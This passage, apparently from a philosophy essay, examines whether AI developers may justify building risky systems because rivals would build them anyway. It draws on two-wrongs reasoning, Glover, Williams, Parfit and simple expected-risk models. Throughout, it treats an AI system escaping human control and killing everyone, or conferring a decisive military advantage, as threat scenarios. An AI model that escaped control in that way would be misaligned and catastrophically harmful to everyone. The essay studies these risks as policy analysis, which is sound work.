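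A dangerous AI system would threaten the rival's engineers, but also a farmer in Peru who has never worked for an AI company and cannot vote in the United States or China. The developer can answer that the rival's system threatens the farmer too, and that the developer is trying to protect him. This is a good answer if building makes the farmer safer, just as pulling someone out of the way of a car is permissible even if it bruises them. But this answer limits what the developer may count in favour of building. Suppose a new American system makes it less likely that China will dominate the United States but more likely that everyone will die. Some Americans might accept that trade, but it is hard to see why the farmer should.

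### Helping to cause the other wrong

Someone who starts a fight usually can't claim self-defence when the other person hits back. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist whom Allhoff quotes, put the blame on the person "who began the affray". An Ohio court ruled in 1876 that the victim of a murderous attack need not run away, but only if the victim was "without fault".

International law has a similar rule, which also counted against Hungary. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. It asked to slow the work down in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then began to pull out three months later.

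AI developers may have helped to create the competition they now cite to justify their work. Musk has said that founding OpenAI sped up the race he had wanted to slow. If he is right, OpenAI can't treat its rivals' speed as simply a fact it had to respond to. That is hard to know, since Google was already working on AI and might have moved just as fast without a new competitor. A company that joined the race later may also have had less influence on it.

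The problem is clearest when two companies each build only because the other does. Each can truthfully say that its competitor is going ahead, but neither project is inevitable, because both companies would stop if they could stop together. Offering to stop if the other does would be a better response than building, and a company that has never made that offer can't claim to have run out of alternatives. Frontier developers that say they can't slow down alone may be in this situation.

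### The developer who concedes nothing

The developer can reply more directly that it has done nothing wrong. Wertz, following Johnson and Blair, points out that a two-wrongs argument has to involve two wrongs. He discusses an elderly man who killed his wife because she was dying slowly and in great pain. The man's defence is that, although killing is normally wrong, letting her suffer would have been worse. Many AI developers don't admit that building AI is wrong, because they think the risk is small or the benefits are worth it. Anyone who accuses them of two-wrongs reasoning is therefore attributing to them an admission they haven't made.

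This is a fair reply, but it makes the rival irrelevant. If the risk is acceptable, it would be acceptable even without competitors, and the developer should defend it with evidence about its own system. We can find out what a developer believes by asking whether it would build the same system if it knew that nobody else would. A developer that says yes doesn't need competition from China to justify building. If it says no, it thinks that building would normally be wrong, and the scheme applies.

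Many developers would probably say that they would still build the system, but more slowly. In that case, they need to justify the hurry. The rival's conduct might justify the extra risk from testing for two months instead of a year, but it has no bearing on the risk that would remain after a year of testing, which the developer has to defend on its merits.

A developer that sees nothing wrong with its own project also has to explain what is wrong with its rival's. If it says the rival is careless, it needs evidence. If it says the rival is building something nobody can control, it should check whether its own project has the same problem.

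"We had no choice" can also be an *excuse* instead of a *justification*. In criminal law, as Allhoff explains, a justification shows that an act wasn't wrong, while an excuse accepts that it was wrong but denies that the person is to blame. Competitive pressure might excuse an engineer or even a chief executive. It would give a legislature no reason to let the company continue, because an excused act is still wrong. (The thought that someone else would have done the same thing anyway raises separate questions.)

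### Tu quoque and common practice

Two other replies resemble the developer's. One is *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", which means answering critics by pointing out that they don't live by what they say, such as telling a critic of AI that she uses a chatbot herself. The other is the appeal to *common practice*, which means defending an act by saying that everyone does it. For example, when Canadian members of parliament asked the visiting Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin about the treatment of Jews and Ukrainians, he said such problems existed around the world, and mentioned black people in the United States and the Irish in the United Kingdom.

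Teachers of logic don't agree on how to classify these replies. Texas State University's *Two Wrongs* treats both as forms of the two-wrongs fallacy. The textbook *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument* lists tu quoque separately and defines two wrongs as claiming that the person being persuaded "would do the same thing". The developer's reply is close to this definition, but it is usually about what a third party would do. In the earlier example, Ruth questioned the data centre as a resident and wasn't planning to build one herself.

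The more important difference is that the developer claims its act will do some good. Kosygin didn't suggest that Soviet discrimination would help anyone in Belfast or Alabama. A developer who says a worse builder will otherwise win is predicting what would happen if it held back, and the prediction could be true. If the developer says only that every other company skips the same safety test, it is appealing to common practice.

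Groarke thinks even an appeal to common practice can sometimes work. Canada has defended tariffs on the grounds that other countries have them, and he thinks one can't dismiss such an argument for its form alone. A company might likewise have a reason not to adopt a costly safeguard alone, but it would still need to show that matching its competitors was better than asking for a rule that bound every company.

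### What Ruth could have said

Suppose Ruth had answered the company's director at the council hearing by saying that two wrongs don't make a right. She would have been correct that his competitor's plans alone didn't give him a reason to build. He would have had to explain what his project would prevent and why nothing less dangerous could prevent it.

But she couldn't have concluded that the council should refuse permission. The director might have had good answers, or he might have denied that the risk was unacceptable. If his competitor was about to release an uncontrollable system, and his own system could contain it, building might have been right even though he had argued for it badly. The council would have known what evidence to ask him for, and would have needed to see it before voting.

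## The excuse that someone else would do it anyway

A company that can't show its AI project would hold a rival back may still say that refusing to build it would make no difference. Two-wrongs reasoning justifies an act by what it will prevent, whereas this excuse is only that the same harm would happen anyway. Philosophers debated this excuse in the 1970s, with weapons research as their main example, and found it harder to refute than it looks.

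### A job in a weapons laboratory

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover, a British philosopher, points out that the same excuse would seem to cover working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the police, since somebody is always willing to take those jobs.

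Few people would accept the excuse from a torturer. But a *consequentialist*, who judges acts only by their consequences, would find it hard to refute, because the consequences seem the same whether or not the scientist takes the job.

Some people say instead that their act makes only a small difference. To test this, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, but the village goes as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, a programmer who is one of a thousand people building a dangerous system can't excuse himself by saying that his part is tiny.

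The weapons scientist can accept all this, because he claims to make no difference at all. If a substitute took one bandit's place, the villagers would lose just as many beans.

Glover rejects the obvious reply, which is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that "the same" has to include everything that affects the result. If every scientist took such a job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, still nothing would change. Ignoring what other people will actually do can also be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off that asked only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and not survive.

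Glover doesn't think an appeal to fairness works either. Lyons had compared people who don't vote because their party will win anyway with people who watch while others push a car uphill. Glover answers that the people who watch make the others push harder, whereas staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, objects that people who care about fairness think it wrong to leave the work to others even when this burdens nobody.

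Fairness has little bearing on the weapons scientist. He argues that others won't hold back, so he isn't taking advantage of anyone's restraint. Fairness would matter if an AI company carried on while its competitors paused. Even on Glover's stricter view, that company would be acting unfairly if it took the customers its competitors were giving up.

Glover argues that the excuse usually leaves out side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he may get used to deceiving people.

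These effects matter most in what Glover calls a *spiral*, in which the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. Refusals could spread through a profession in the same way, although Glover warns that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by refusing. Glover remarks that it would be different for someone like Bertrand Russell. It may also have been different for Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project. Glover thinks we should accept the excuse if the side effects really are too weak. He also considers what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that a brave person takes no part in lies, even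 if lies come to rule the world. He admires people who live by it, but thinks it can amount to avoiding wrongdoing oneself while other people suffer for it. He suggests that it may sometimes be better not to publicize the cases in which the excuse works.

### George and the keener colleague

In 1973, another British philosopher, Bernard Williams, had already used a weapons job to criticize *utilitarianism*, the kind of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being. *Against Utilitarianism* tells the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain on the family is harming his small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man tells George that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without such scruples,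 who is likely to pursue the research more zealously.

So George hears that refusing would make things worse, which is close to the argument for building AI before a careless rival does. But George would help by doing the job less well than his colleague. An AI company that has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence can't help in that way, so it has to claim that it will do the work more safely.

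According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams was objecting less to the utilitarian answer, that George should accept the job, than to how utilitarians reach it. They hold George as responsible for what his colleague would do as for what he does himself. They also treat his convictions as one more consideration to weigh, which can be outweighed if the colleague is keen enough. On this reading, people often misunderstand the story by taking it as a simple counterexample, in which utilitarianism tells George to accept and he obviously shouldn't.

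Williams uses *integrity* to mean not honesty but wholeness, the connection between people's actions and the commitments they have built their lives around. If George has to drop his commitments whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences, their projects determine what he does, rather than his own.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) gives the utilitarian answer that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having. Glover adds that moral feelings can mislead us. An atheist who had to go to church as a child may still feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday, and is right to ignore the feeling.

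Williams also doubted that side effects could give George a utilitarian reason to refuse the job. George isn't a public figure, so few people would follow his example. If taking the job were otherwise for the best, a utilitarian would have to regard any guilt George felt about it as irrational. Williams and Glover therefore agree that the consequences can favour taking a job like this, but disagree about whether that makes taking it right.

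A consequentialist thinks the excuse is good whenever it is true, once every side effect is counted, and that George even has a duty to accept if his replacement would do more harm. A non-consequentialist can agree about the facts and still think accepting is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. Most non-consequentialist theories say it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first.

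In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) looks for cases in which both sides could approve of a harmful job. He grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but points to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have. MacAskill argues that a harmful job can be acceptable if it leaves nobody worse off than the replacement would have, or if the harm is an unintended side effect of doing much more good. He still rules out working as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard.

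### Harm that people do together

The excuse is most troubling when everyone in a group can use it. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, but no one person's action seems to make a difference. Each person can then say, apparently correctly, that they might as well carry on.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two men shooting him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man made him worse off. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit answered that the two men harmed him together, and that each acted wrongly as a member of the group that did so.

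Parfit defines the group who together cause a harm as the smallest set of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. In his example of two gunmen who kill a man, the victim would also have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers.

His rule also clears some people who do take part. Suppose X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y knows this and can save someone else's life, but only in a way that also kills Parfit, immediately and painlessly. Y does so, but wouldn't have if X hadn't poisoned Parfit. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X alone is the real murderer.

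By 1988 Parfit had partly changed his mind. In an unfinished draft from that year, *What We Together Do*, he argued that two people can act wrongly together although neither acts wrongly alone. By "wrongly" he meant failing to produce the best possible outcome, whether or not anyone deserves blame. I take your choice as given when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what *we* should do. So each of us can do the best we can, given what the other does, while together we do much worse than we could. Similarly, each AI developer can be right that advanced AI will be built even if that developer abstains, although the technology would not be built if they all abstained.

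The draft compares outcomes to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher up. Two people with a bad outcome may be in a *flat valley*, where trying alone for something better changes nothing, so anyone who sees even the slightest chance that others will join in ought to try. Or they may be on a *lower peak*, where trying alone makes things worse, so whether to try depends on what the others are likely to do.

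In Parfit's terms, people who call a lone pause in AI development futile are describing a flat valley, where acting alone changes nothing. People who expect a lone pause to hand victory to someone reckless are describing a lower peak, where acting alone makes things worse. Parfit admits that the difference can be slight, because trying usually involves some loss, and even a small loss turns a flat valley into a lower peak. But a small loss to one company is a much weaker reason to keep building than a greater danger to everyone.

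### Whether anyone would really take the job

In George's story, somebody else will certainly take the job, but real employers can't be so sure of that. *Replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the agent did not, is usually partial.

Replaceability was one of the first ideas of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. For example, a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations hasn't saved a hundred extra lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them. In 2015 the organization announced that it now gave the idea less weight. It had seen people use replaceability to ignore the harm a job did, and had itself used it to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. It apologized for not clarifying its views sooner.

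If someone else would do your job in your place, your effect is smaller than it looks, but that alone doesn't establish how much smaller. When you turn down a skilled job, it often stays empty because the employer can't find anyone suitable at the same salary. If someone else takes it, they will probably be worse at it, since you were the first choice. In a harmful job, that may mean less harm. The replacement also leaves some other job undone, with effects that are hard to trace.

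Suppose a skilled engineer would do 100 units of harm by working on a dangerous project. The harm she adds by joining depends on what would happen if she refused.

| If she refuses | Expected harm without her | Harm she adds by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The job stays empty | 0 | 100 |
| There is a 60% chance of a replacement who does 90 units | 54 | 46 |
| There is a 60% chance of a keener replacement who does 120 units | 72 | 28 |
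| An exact equal is certain to replace her | 100 | 0 |
| A keener replacement who does 120 units is certain | 120 | −20 |

The excuse assumes the fourth row, but George's case is in the fifth. MacAskill assumes nearly the same as the fourth row when he argues that an altruist who joins a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off, because another engineer would cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be emitted. But if the job has a 40% chance of staying empty, accepting it does a good deal of harm, even if the replacement would be keener. With these invented numbers, the engineer would do good by accepting only if the chance of a keener replacement stepping in were more than 83% (100 divided by 120). Even a quarter of the harm is a great deal when a project could kill millions of people.

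AI companies act as if their best researchers are hard to replace. When DeepMind prepared to bid for OpenAI's first researchers in 2015, Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay, which he would have had little reason to do if they were easy to replace. The excuse therefore fits a junior employee better than a leading scientist. Someone who isn't sure how replaceable they are can ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

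### For whom the outcome is fixed

Suppose several companies in different countries are trying to build a dangerous AI system. One engineer who resigns may delay it by a few days, or very slightly reduce the chance of disaster. Even a tiny change in risk matters when many lives are at stake. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an AI engineer's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, that would amount to about 800 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

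Researchers who are each replaceable may not be replaceable as a group. If a hundred senior researchers resigned together, the effect would be much larger than if they left one at a time over ten years, because their employer would have to replace them all at once from a small field.

The excuse also gets weaker as the actor using it gets larger. A company can point to any competitor, but a government can point only to companies abroad. If all the governments with such companies acted together, they would have nobody left to point to. Governments might still fail to agree, or miss a secret project.

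### Three developers

Imagine that only three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can build a certain system. They all think it has a 30% chance of killing everyone, whether one company finishes it or all three do. Each would stop if the other two did, but not otherwise.

If Alder stops alone, Birch and Cedar carry on and the risk stays at 30%. The same is true of Birch and of Cedar, so each company is right that stopping alone would make no difference. But if all three stopped, the risk would be zero. Even two stopping would be enough, because the third would then follow.

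Parfit's rule has a problem here, because any two of the three companies could have prevented the harm, so there is no single smallest group. He noticed this kind of problem and thought the rule needed an addition. It would be perverse to clear all three companies just because they could have prevented the disaster in more than one way.

Stopping alone would achieve nothing, so Alder has no consequentialist duty to do it. But Parfit argues in the same book that a person who has done the best single act available may still not have done what he ought. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better, and persuaded the group to do so if he could. Alder should therefore tell the other two that it would stop if they did, and ask whether they would stop on the same condition. Otherwise all three might keep building only because none of them knew what the others would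 accept.

Promising to pause once the others do is also much safer than pausing alone. Alder can make that offer even when pausing alone would make things worse. Alder would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and the talks would take time. But if the offer had only a one-in-twenty chance of working and making it added no danger, it would cut the risk from 30% to 28.5%, saving about 120 million lives in expectation.

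### Working to keep the outcome fixed

Alder can be right that it can't prevent the system from being built by acting alone, and still be at fault for not trying to change that. How much it is obliged to do depends on its chances of success and on what it would have to sacrifice. Alder's chief executive can call the other two companies, while a junior engineer may be able to do little more than sign a letter.

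The AI company employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 made such an attempt while their employers were still building advanced AI. Glover feared that a weapons scientist who campaigned against weapons research would look like a hypocrite. The signers took that risk, though their warning may be harder to dismiss because they make a living from the technology.

The excuse is much weaker for a company that works to make the outcome inevitable. Suppose Alder publicly vows never to stop, or lobbies against the inspections the other two would need to trust it. Birch and Cedar will each stop only if both of the other companies do, so if they believe Alder's vow, neither will stop. Alder can still say truthfully that they will build the system anyway, but its own conduct is part of the reason they will.

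Parfit makes a similar point about the two gunmen. If each is certain that the other is about to fire, neither shot makes a difference. But if they had agreed beforehand to shoot, and neither would have acted without the other's agreement, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, which was wrong even on a consequentialist view. Similarly, Alder can't defend itself by saying only that it was too late to stop the others, because it also has to answer for what it did while they could still have been persuaded.

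Alder's position would be better if Cedar were determined to build regardless, and Alder and Birch were building only because of Cedar. Then only Cedar could have prevented the harm by stopping. Alder and Birch would be like Y, who kills a man already dying of X's poison. But Parfit approved of what Y did because it saved somebody's life, so Alder and Birch would still have to show what good their own building does.

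## When a safer builder lowers the total risk

To show that its project does some good, a developer has to compare the danger to the world if it builds advanced AI with the danger if it doesn't. Four numbers are enough for a first attempt at this comparison.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | The chance that the rival builds if we abstain |
| *a* | The chance of catastrophe if we finish first |
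| *b* | The chance of catastrophe if the rival finishes first |
| *w* | Our chance of finishing first if we build |

For now, a catastrophe means that an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. If we abstain, this can happen only if the rival builds, so the risk is *q* × *b*. If we build, we assume the rival builds too and one of us finishes first, so the risk is *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*. The *counterfactual risk* of our project is the risk if we build minus the risk if we abstain. If it is negative, our project makes the world safer, which is roughly what Anthropic says about itself.

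The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

### A rival that is certain to build

If the inevitability claim is literally true, the rival builds whatever we do. Then *q* is 1, and the risk of abstaining is simply *b*. Building is safer if

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* < *b*

Subtracting (1 − *w*) × *b* from both sides leaves *w* × *a* < *w* × *b*. So if we have any chance of finishing first, building is safer whenever *a* is smaller than *b*.

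The decision now depends only on whether the company's risk, *a*, is lower than its rival's, *b*, however large both risks are. A company with a 90% chance of killing everyone should build if its rival's chance is 91%, just as a company with a one-in-a-million chance should build if its rival's is two in a million. Moving from whether anyone should build to who should build means no longer asking if *a* is low enough to be worth the benefits. Within this model, that move is correct if the rival really is certain to build.

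Suppose *a* is 10%, *b* is 20% and the developer has an even chance of finishing first. The risk is then 15% if the developer builds (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20%) and 20% if it abstains. With eight billion people alive, that 5-point difference saves 400 million lives in expectation. If those numbers were right, it would be hard to tell the developer to stay out.

### A rival that might hold back

If the rival isn't certain to build, the risk of abstaining falls to 20% times *q*. At *q* = 75% it equals the 15% risk of building, and below that abstaining is safer. So a company that is only half as dangerous as its rival would still make the world more dangerous by building, unless the rival were at least 75% likely to go ahead. (How likely China is to do so without an American competitor is much harder to say than how likely somebody is to build AI eventually.)

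In general, the break-even value of *q* is 1 − *w* × (1 − *a*/*b*), so it depends on our chance of finishing first and on how our risk compares with the rival's.

| Our risk as a share of the rival's | Our chance of finishing first | How likely the rival must be to build |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 90% | 55% |
| Half | 50% | 75% |
| Half | 10% | 95% |
| Nine tenths | 50% | 95% |
| One tenth | 50% | 55% |

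A small company that joins the race late has a low *w*, so it needs to be nearly certain about its rivals, and a general feeling that AI is coming is not enough. The same is true of a company only slightly more careful than its rivals.

### What hurrying does to the numbers

So far, we have assumed that a race doesn't change *a* or *b*. But a rival without competitors can take its time, and our entry may make both of us hurry. Suppose that racing raises *a* from 10% to 15% and *b* from 20% to 26%. Building then carries a risk of 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 26%, or 20.5%. Abstaining still carries a risk of at most 20%, because the rival then works at its own pace. So building is worse even if the rival is certain to build, and even though we are much safer than the rival.

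Comparing our hurried project (a 15% risk) with the rival's hurried project (26%) is a mistake, because the risk without us would have been 20%. Our project lowers the risk by five points if we win and raises it by six if we lose.

There are good reasons to think that racing raises the risk. *Against racing to AGI* considers a race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI systems, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaced it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when they find that it is.

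People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as automated researchers, so slower development also slows safety research. That is partly true, but some of the dangers require new laws or trust between governments, and a faster AI company doesn't produce either one sooner. It is harder to say how much racing raises the risk. If it added only three points to each side, building would carry an 18% risk and still be better than leaving a determined rival alone.

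Care also takes time, so *a* and *w* aren't independent. Suppose much longer testing would cut our own risk from 10% to 2% but lower our chance of finishing first from 50% to 20%. The total risk would rise from 15% to 16.4%, because the more dangerous rival would now usually win. If we instead tested less, raising our risk to 12% and our chance of winning to 70%, the total would fall to 14.4%. A sincere developer could therefore use the model to justify skipping its own safety tests. A rival that believes *we* are the dangerous ones can reason the same way, and if both developers cut their testing, the rival's risk will rise above 20%.

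### Trying for a delay

Treating the choice as one between building and abstaining leaves out a third option, trying to get both sides to wait. An article in Lawfare compares the AI race to a footrace with a prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. If those are the only outcomes, each runner should run as fast as possible. But the article argues that canceling the race is obviously the best choice if both runners can agree to it.

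The other developer may refuse to delay. Suppose that a coordinated delay would lower the risk from the original 15% to 5%, with some risk remaining because somebody might cheat or the AI might still go wrong later. If the attempt to coordinate fails, we race with a smaller lead, and the risk rises to 17%. Success lowers the risk by ten percentage points and failure raises it by two, so the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 2/(2 + 10), or one in six. If failure raised the risk by five points instead, the chance would have to be above one in three.

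niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, made a more elaborate calculation of this kind for the United States and China. It was a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from a range of guesses. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than not racing. But pushing for an international project to build the technology came out better still if the push had at least a 20% chance of succeeding. The resemblance to one in six is a coincidence, since niplav's inputs are one person's guesses and the inputs here are invented. But the result is useful because it comes from someone who found for racing. Even with those inputs, a likely failure was worth attempting.

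### When the second system matters too

The formula counts only the risk from whoever finishes first. That makes sense if the winner's AI either kills everyone or stops anybody else from building a dangerous one. But a careful developer may be unwilling or unable to stop its rivals. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges people who want to beat China to AGI to say what happens next. If the United States wins by a year and then does nothing to stop China, China reaches AGI a year later.

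In that case the world has to survive both systems. With a 10% risk from ours and a 20% risk from the rival's, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%, compared with 20% if we had stayed out. As with the second explosives depot, the rival's determination to build doesn't help our case for building at all. To break even, our system would have to cut the risk from the rival's system from 20% to about 11%. It might do that by finding better safety methods that the rival adopts, or by defending people against the rival's AI.

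Grace made a similar point in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the shore by stepping carefully. One person realizes that sprinting might break the ice, but bets that they can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint. The bet could be right, since *a* may well be smaller than *b*, but two people running put more strain on the ice than one.

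In a classic arms race, Grace writes, either side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be a losing move. She lists several factors that determine what kind of game it is, and most of them correspond to something in the model. They include how much safety improves by going slower, whether one side's investments in safety protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger rises when another competitor speeds up, and how the others respond.

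The model also simplifies by treating *q* as a fact about the rival that doesn't depend on what the government does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that holds back makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. If so, a government can't determine *q* before deciding what to do, because its decision changes *q*.

The model also has only two builders, who each decide once. Real governments and companies can change course when they see what the others do, and they can keep building while spending more on safety.

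### Benefits, and the fear of a dictatorship

People build AI partly to keep somebody else from building it, but they also expect it to bring medicines and wealth. Many of them fear a rival that keeps control of its AI as much as one that loses control. An analyst can account for these motives by giving each outcome a value and multiplying that value by the outcome's probability.

Suppose extinction counts as −100 and the benefits of an AI under control as +20. If the rival finishes first and keeps control of its AI, we also get those benefits but live under its domination, which counts as −30. If nobody builds, the outcome counts as zero.

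| Who finishes first | Extinction | Benefits | Domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We do | 10% × −100 = −10 | 90% × 20 = +18 | 0 | +8 |
| The rival does | 20% × −100 = −20 | 80% × 20 = +16 | 80% × −30 = −24 | −28 |

With an even chance of finishing first, building is worth −10 and abstaining is worth −28 times *q*, so building is better if the rival is more than about 36% likely to go ahead. Adding benefits and domination has lowered this threshold from 75%, which makes the case for building much stronger. If extinction counted as −1,000, though, the threshold would go back up to 70%.

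The absolute size of the danger matters again here because there is something to weigh it against. A developer that had no rival and was sure to finish first would still expect a gain of 8, so it would build. It would be defending its project on the merits, as a developer that denies doing anything wrong should. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out when a country would rather not build even if its rival stays out. A 10% chance of losing control is enough if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

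How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect that threshold, because a rival that stays out can't win. So the horror of living under a Chinese superintelligence is a reason for the United States to care whether China is building one, but not a reason to break an agreement that China is keeping. A commenter on the post objects that the prize might be much bigger than the post assumes, because winning could let the person deciding live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That would raise the threshold, at least for leaders who think about their own lives this way.

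It also matters whose benefits are counted. Grace points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. If both companies would produce the same medicines, which one wins affects only who gets the profits.

### If it doesn't matter who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think *a* and *b* are both close to 1. In the book's online supplement, they answer "No" to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that today's methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that nobody understands enough to fix this. By their comparison, the people who ran the Chernobyl reactor had a well-understood machine and safety manuals, which they ignored, while AI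 engineers have nothing comparable. They also argue that a builder's good intentions don't help, because an AI doesn't get its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it.

Suppose that *a* is 97% and *b* is 99%, with an even chance of finishing first. If the rival is certain to build, we still lower the risk by building, from 99% to 98%. But if there is even a 2% chance that the rival will hold back, we should abstain. Any serious prospect of stopping everyone is worth far more than the one percentage point gained by having a careful builder, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that stopping is possible and might not be very hard. They think the main obstacle is that world leaders haven't grasped the danger.

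Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong about *a*. A Lawfare review finds their book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Someone who thinks careful engineers could reduce the risk to 5% has a reason to care who the engineers are. But that person disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about engineering, and pointing to China doesn't resolve that disagreement.

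*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a 2026 forum essay whose author claims no expertise, questions whether *b* is larger than *a* even for people with less extreme views. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party is preoccupied with staying in power, which an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten. Someone who thinks the Party mainly wants power might therefore trust it more to stop such a machine. The essay also notes that China has refused to buy available Nvidia chips in order to support its own chip industry, which suggests that winning the AI race is not its overriding priority.

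The essay also mentions Chernobyl as a counterpoint. Officials in an authoritarian state may hide a problem to avoid being labelled troublemakers, and a whistleblower who went to the public would probably be punished. The essay does show that a state's being authoritarian isn't much evidence that it is more likely to lose control of AI, though it doesn't show that China would be the safer builder.

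### If it matters a great deal

Advocates of a democratic lead think *b* is much larger than *a*, mostly because of what an authoritarian government would do with an AI that obeyed it. *Against racing to AGI* collects several statements of this view. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest single risk. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described winning the race as imperative.

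Suppose someone cares only about avoiding Chinese domination. If the United States abstains, the chance of domination is *q*. If the United States races, it is 1 − *w*, the chance that China wins. (This ignores the possibility that China loses control.) This person should want to race only if *q* is greater than 1 − *w*. If China would have a 40% chance of winning a race but only a 30% chance of building superintelligence without one, racing makes Chinese domination more likely, and this person should oppose it no matter how bad domination would be.

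Advocates can answer that *q* is high and that America's lead makes *w* high too, which would be a good answer if they could support it. But a country can finish a race ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if there had been no race. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says such arguments tend to leave out this distinction.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example that seems to favour building. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. If it abstains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, outcomes the United States regards as equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival will therefore build, because building halves the chance of the worst outcome.

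The example depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. If only extinction counts, the 20% must be multiplied by the chance that China loses control, and abstaining is safer unless that chance is above 50%. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but they don't want their case to depend on governments thinking like him.

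Instead, they argue that the people who favour racing have underestimated its dangers by their own assumptions. If superintelligence gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage, then a rival that sees an American project nearing completion has a reason to attack it first. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be very close, and the US wouldn't have the lead that was supposed to give it time for careful testing. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped. Even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

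The total risk combines all of these dangers. Suppose the American project has a 5% chance of starting a war, then a 10% chance of escaping control, and then a 7% chance of ending American democracy. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.93, or about 79.5%, so the total risk is about 20.5%. At that level, the United States should no longer build in Katzke and Futerman's example. A supporter of racing could dispute each figure but would have to include all three dangers.

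### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Supporters of racing often say that the two countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both would be better off if neither raced than if both did, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. *Against racing to AGI* starts from a table with that structure and revises it in three steps. In the original table, a country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its opponent races.

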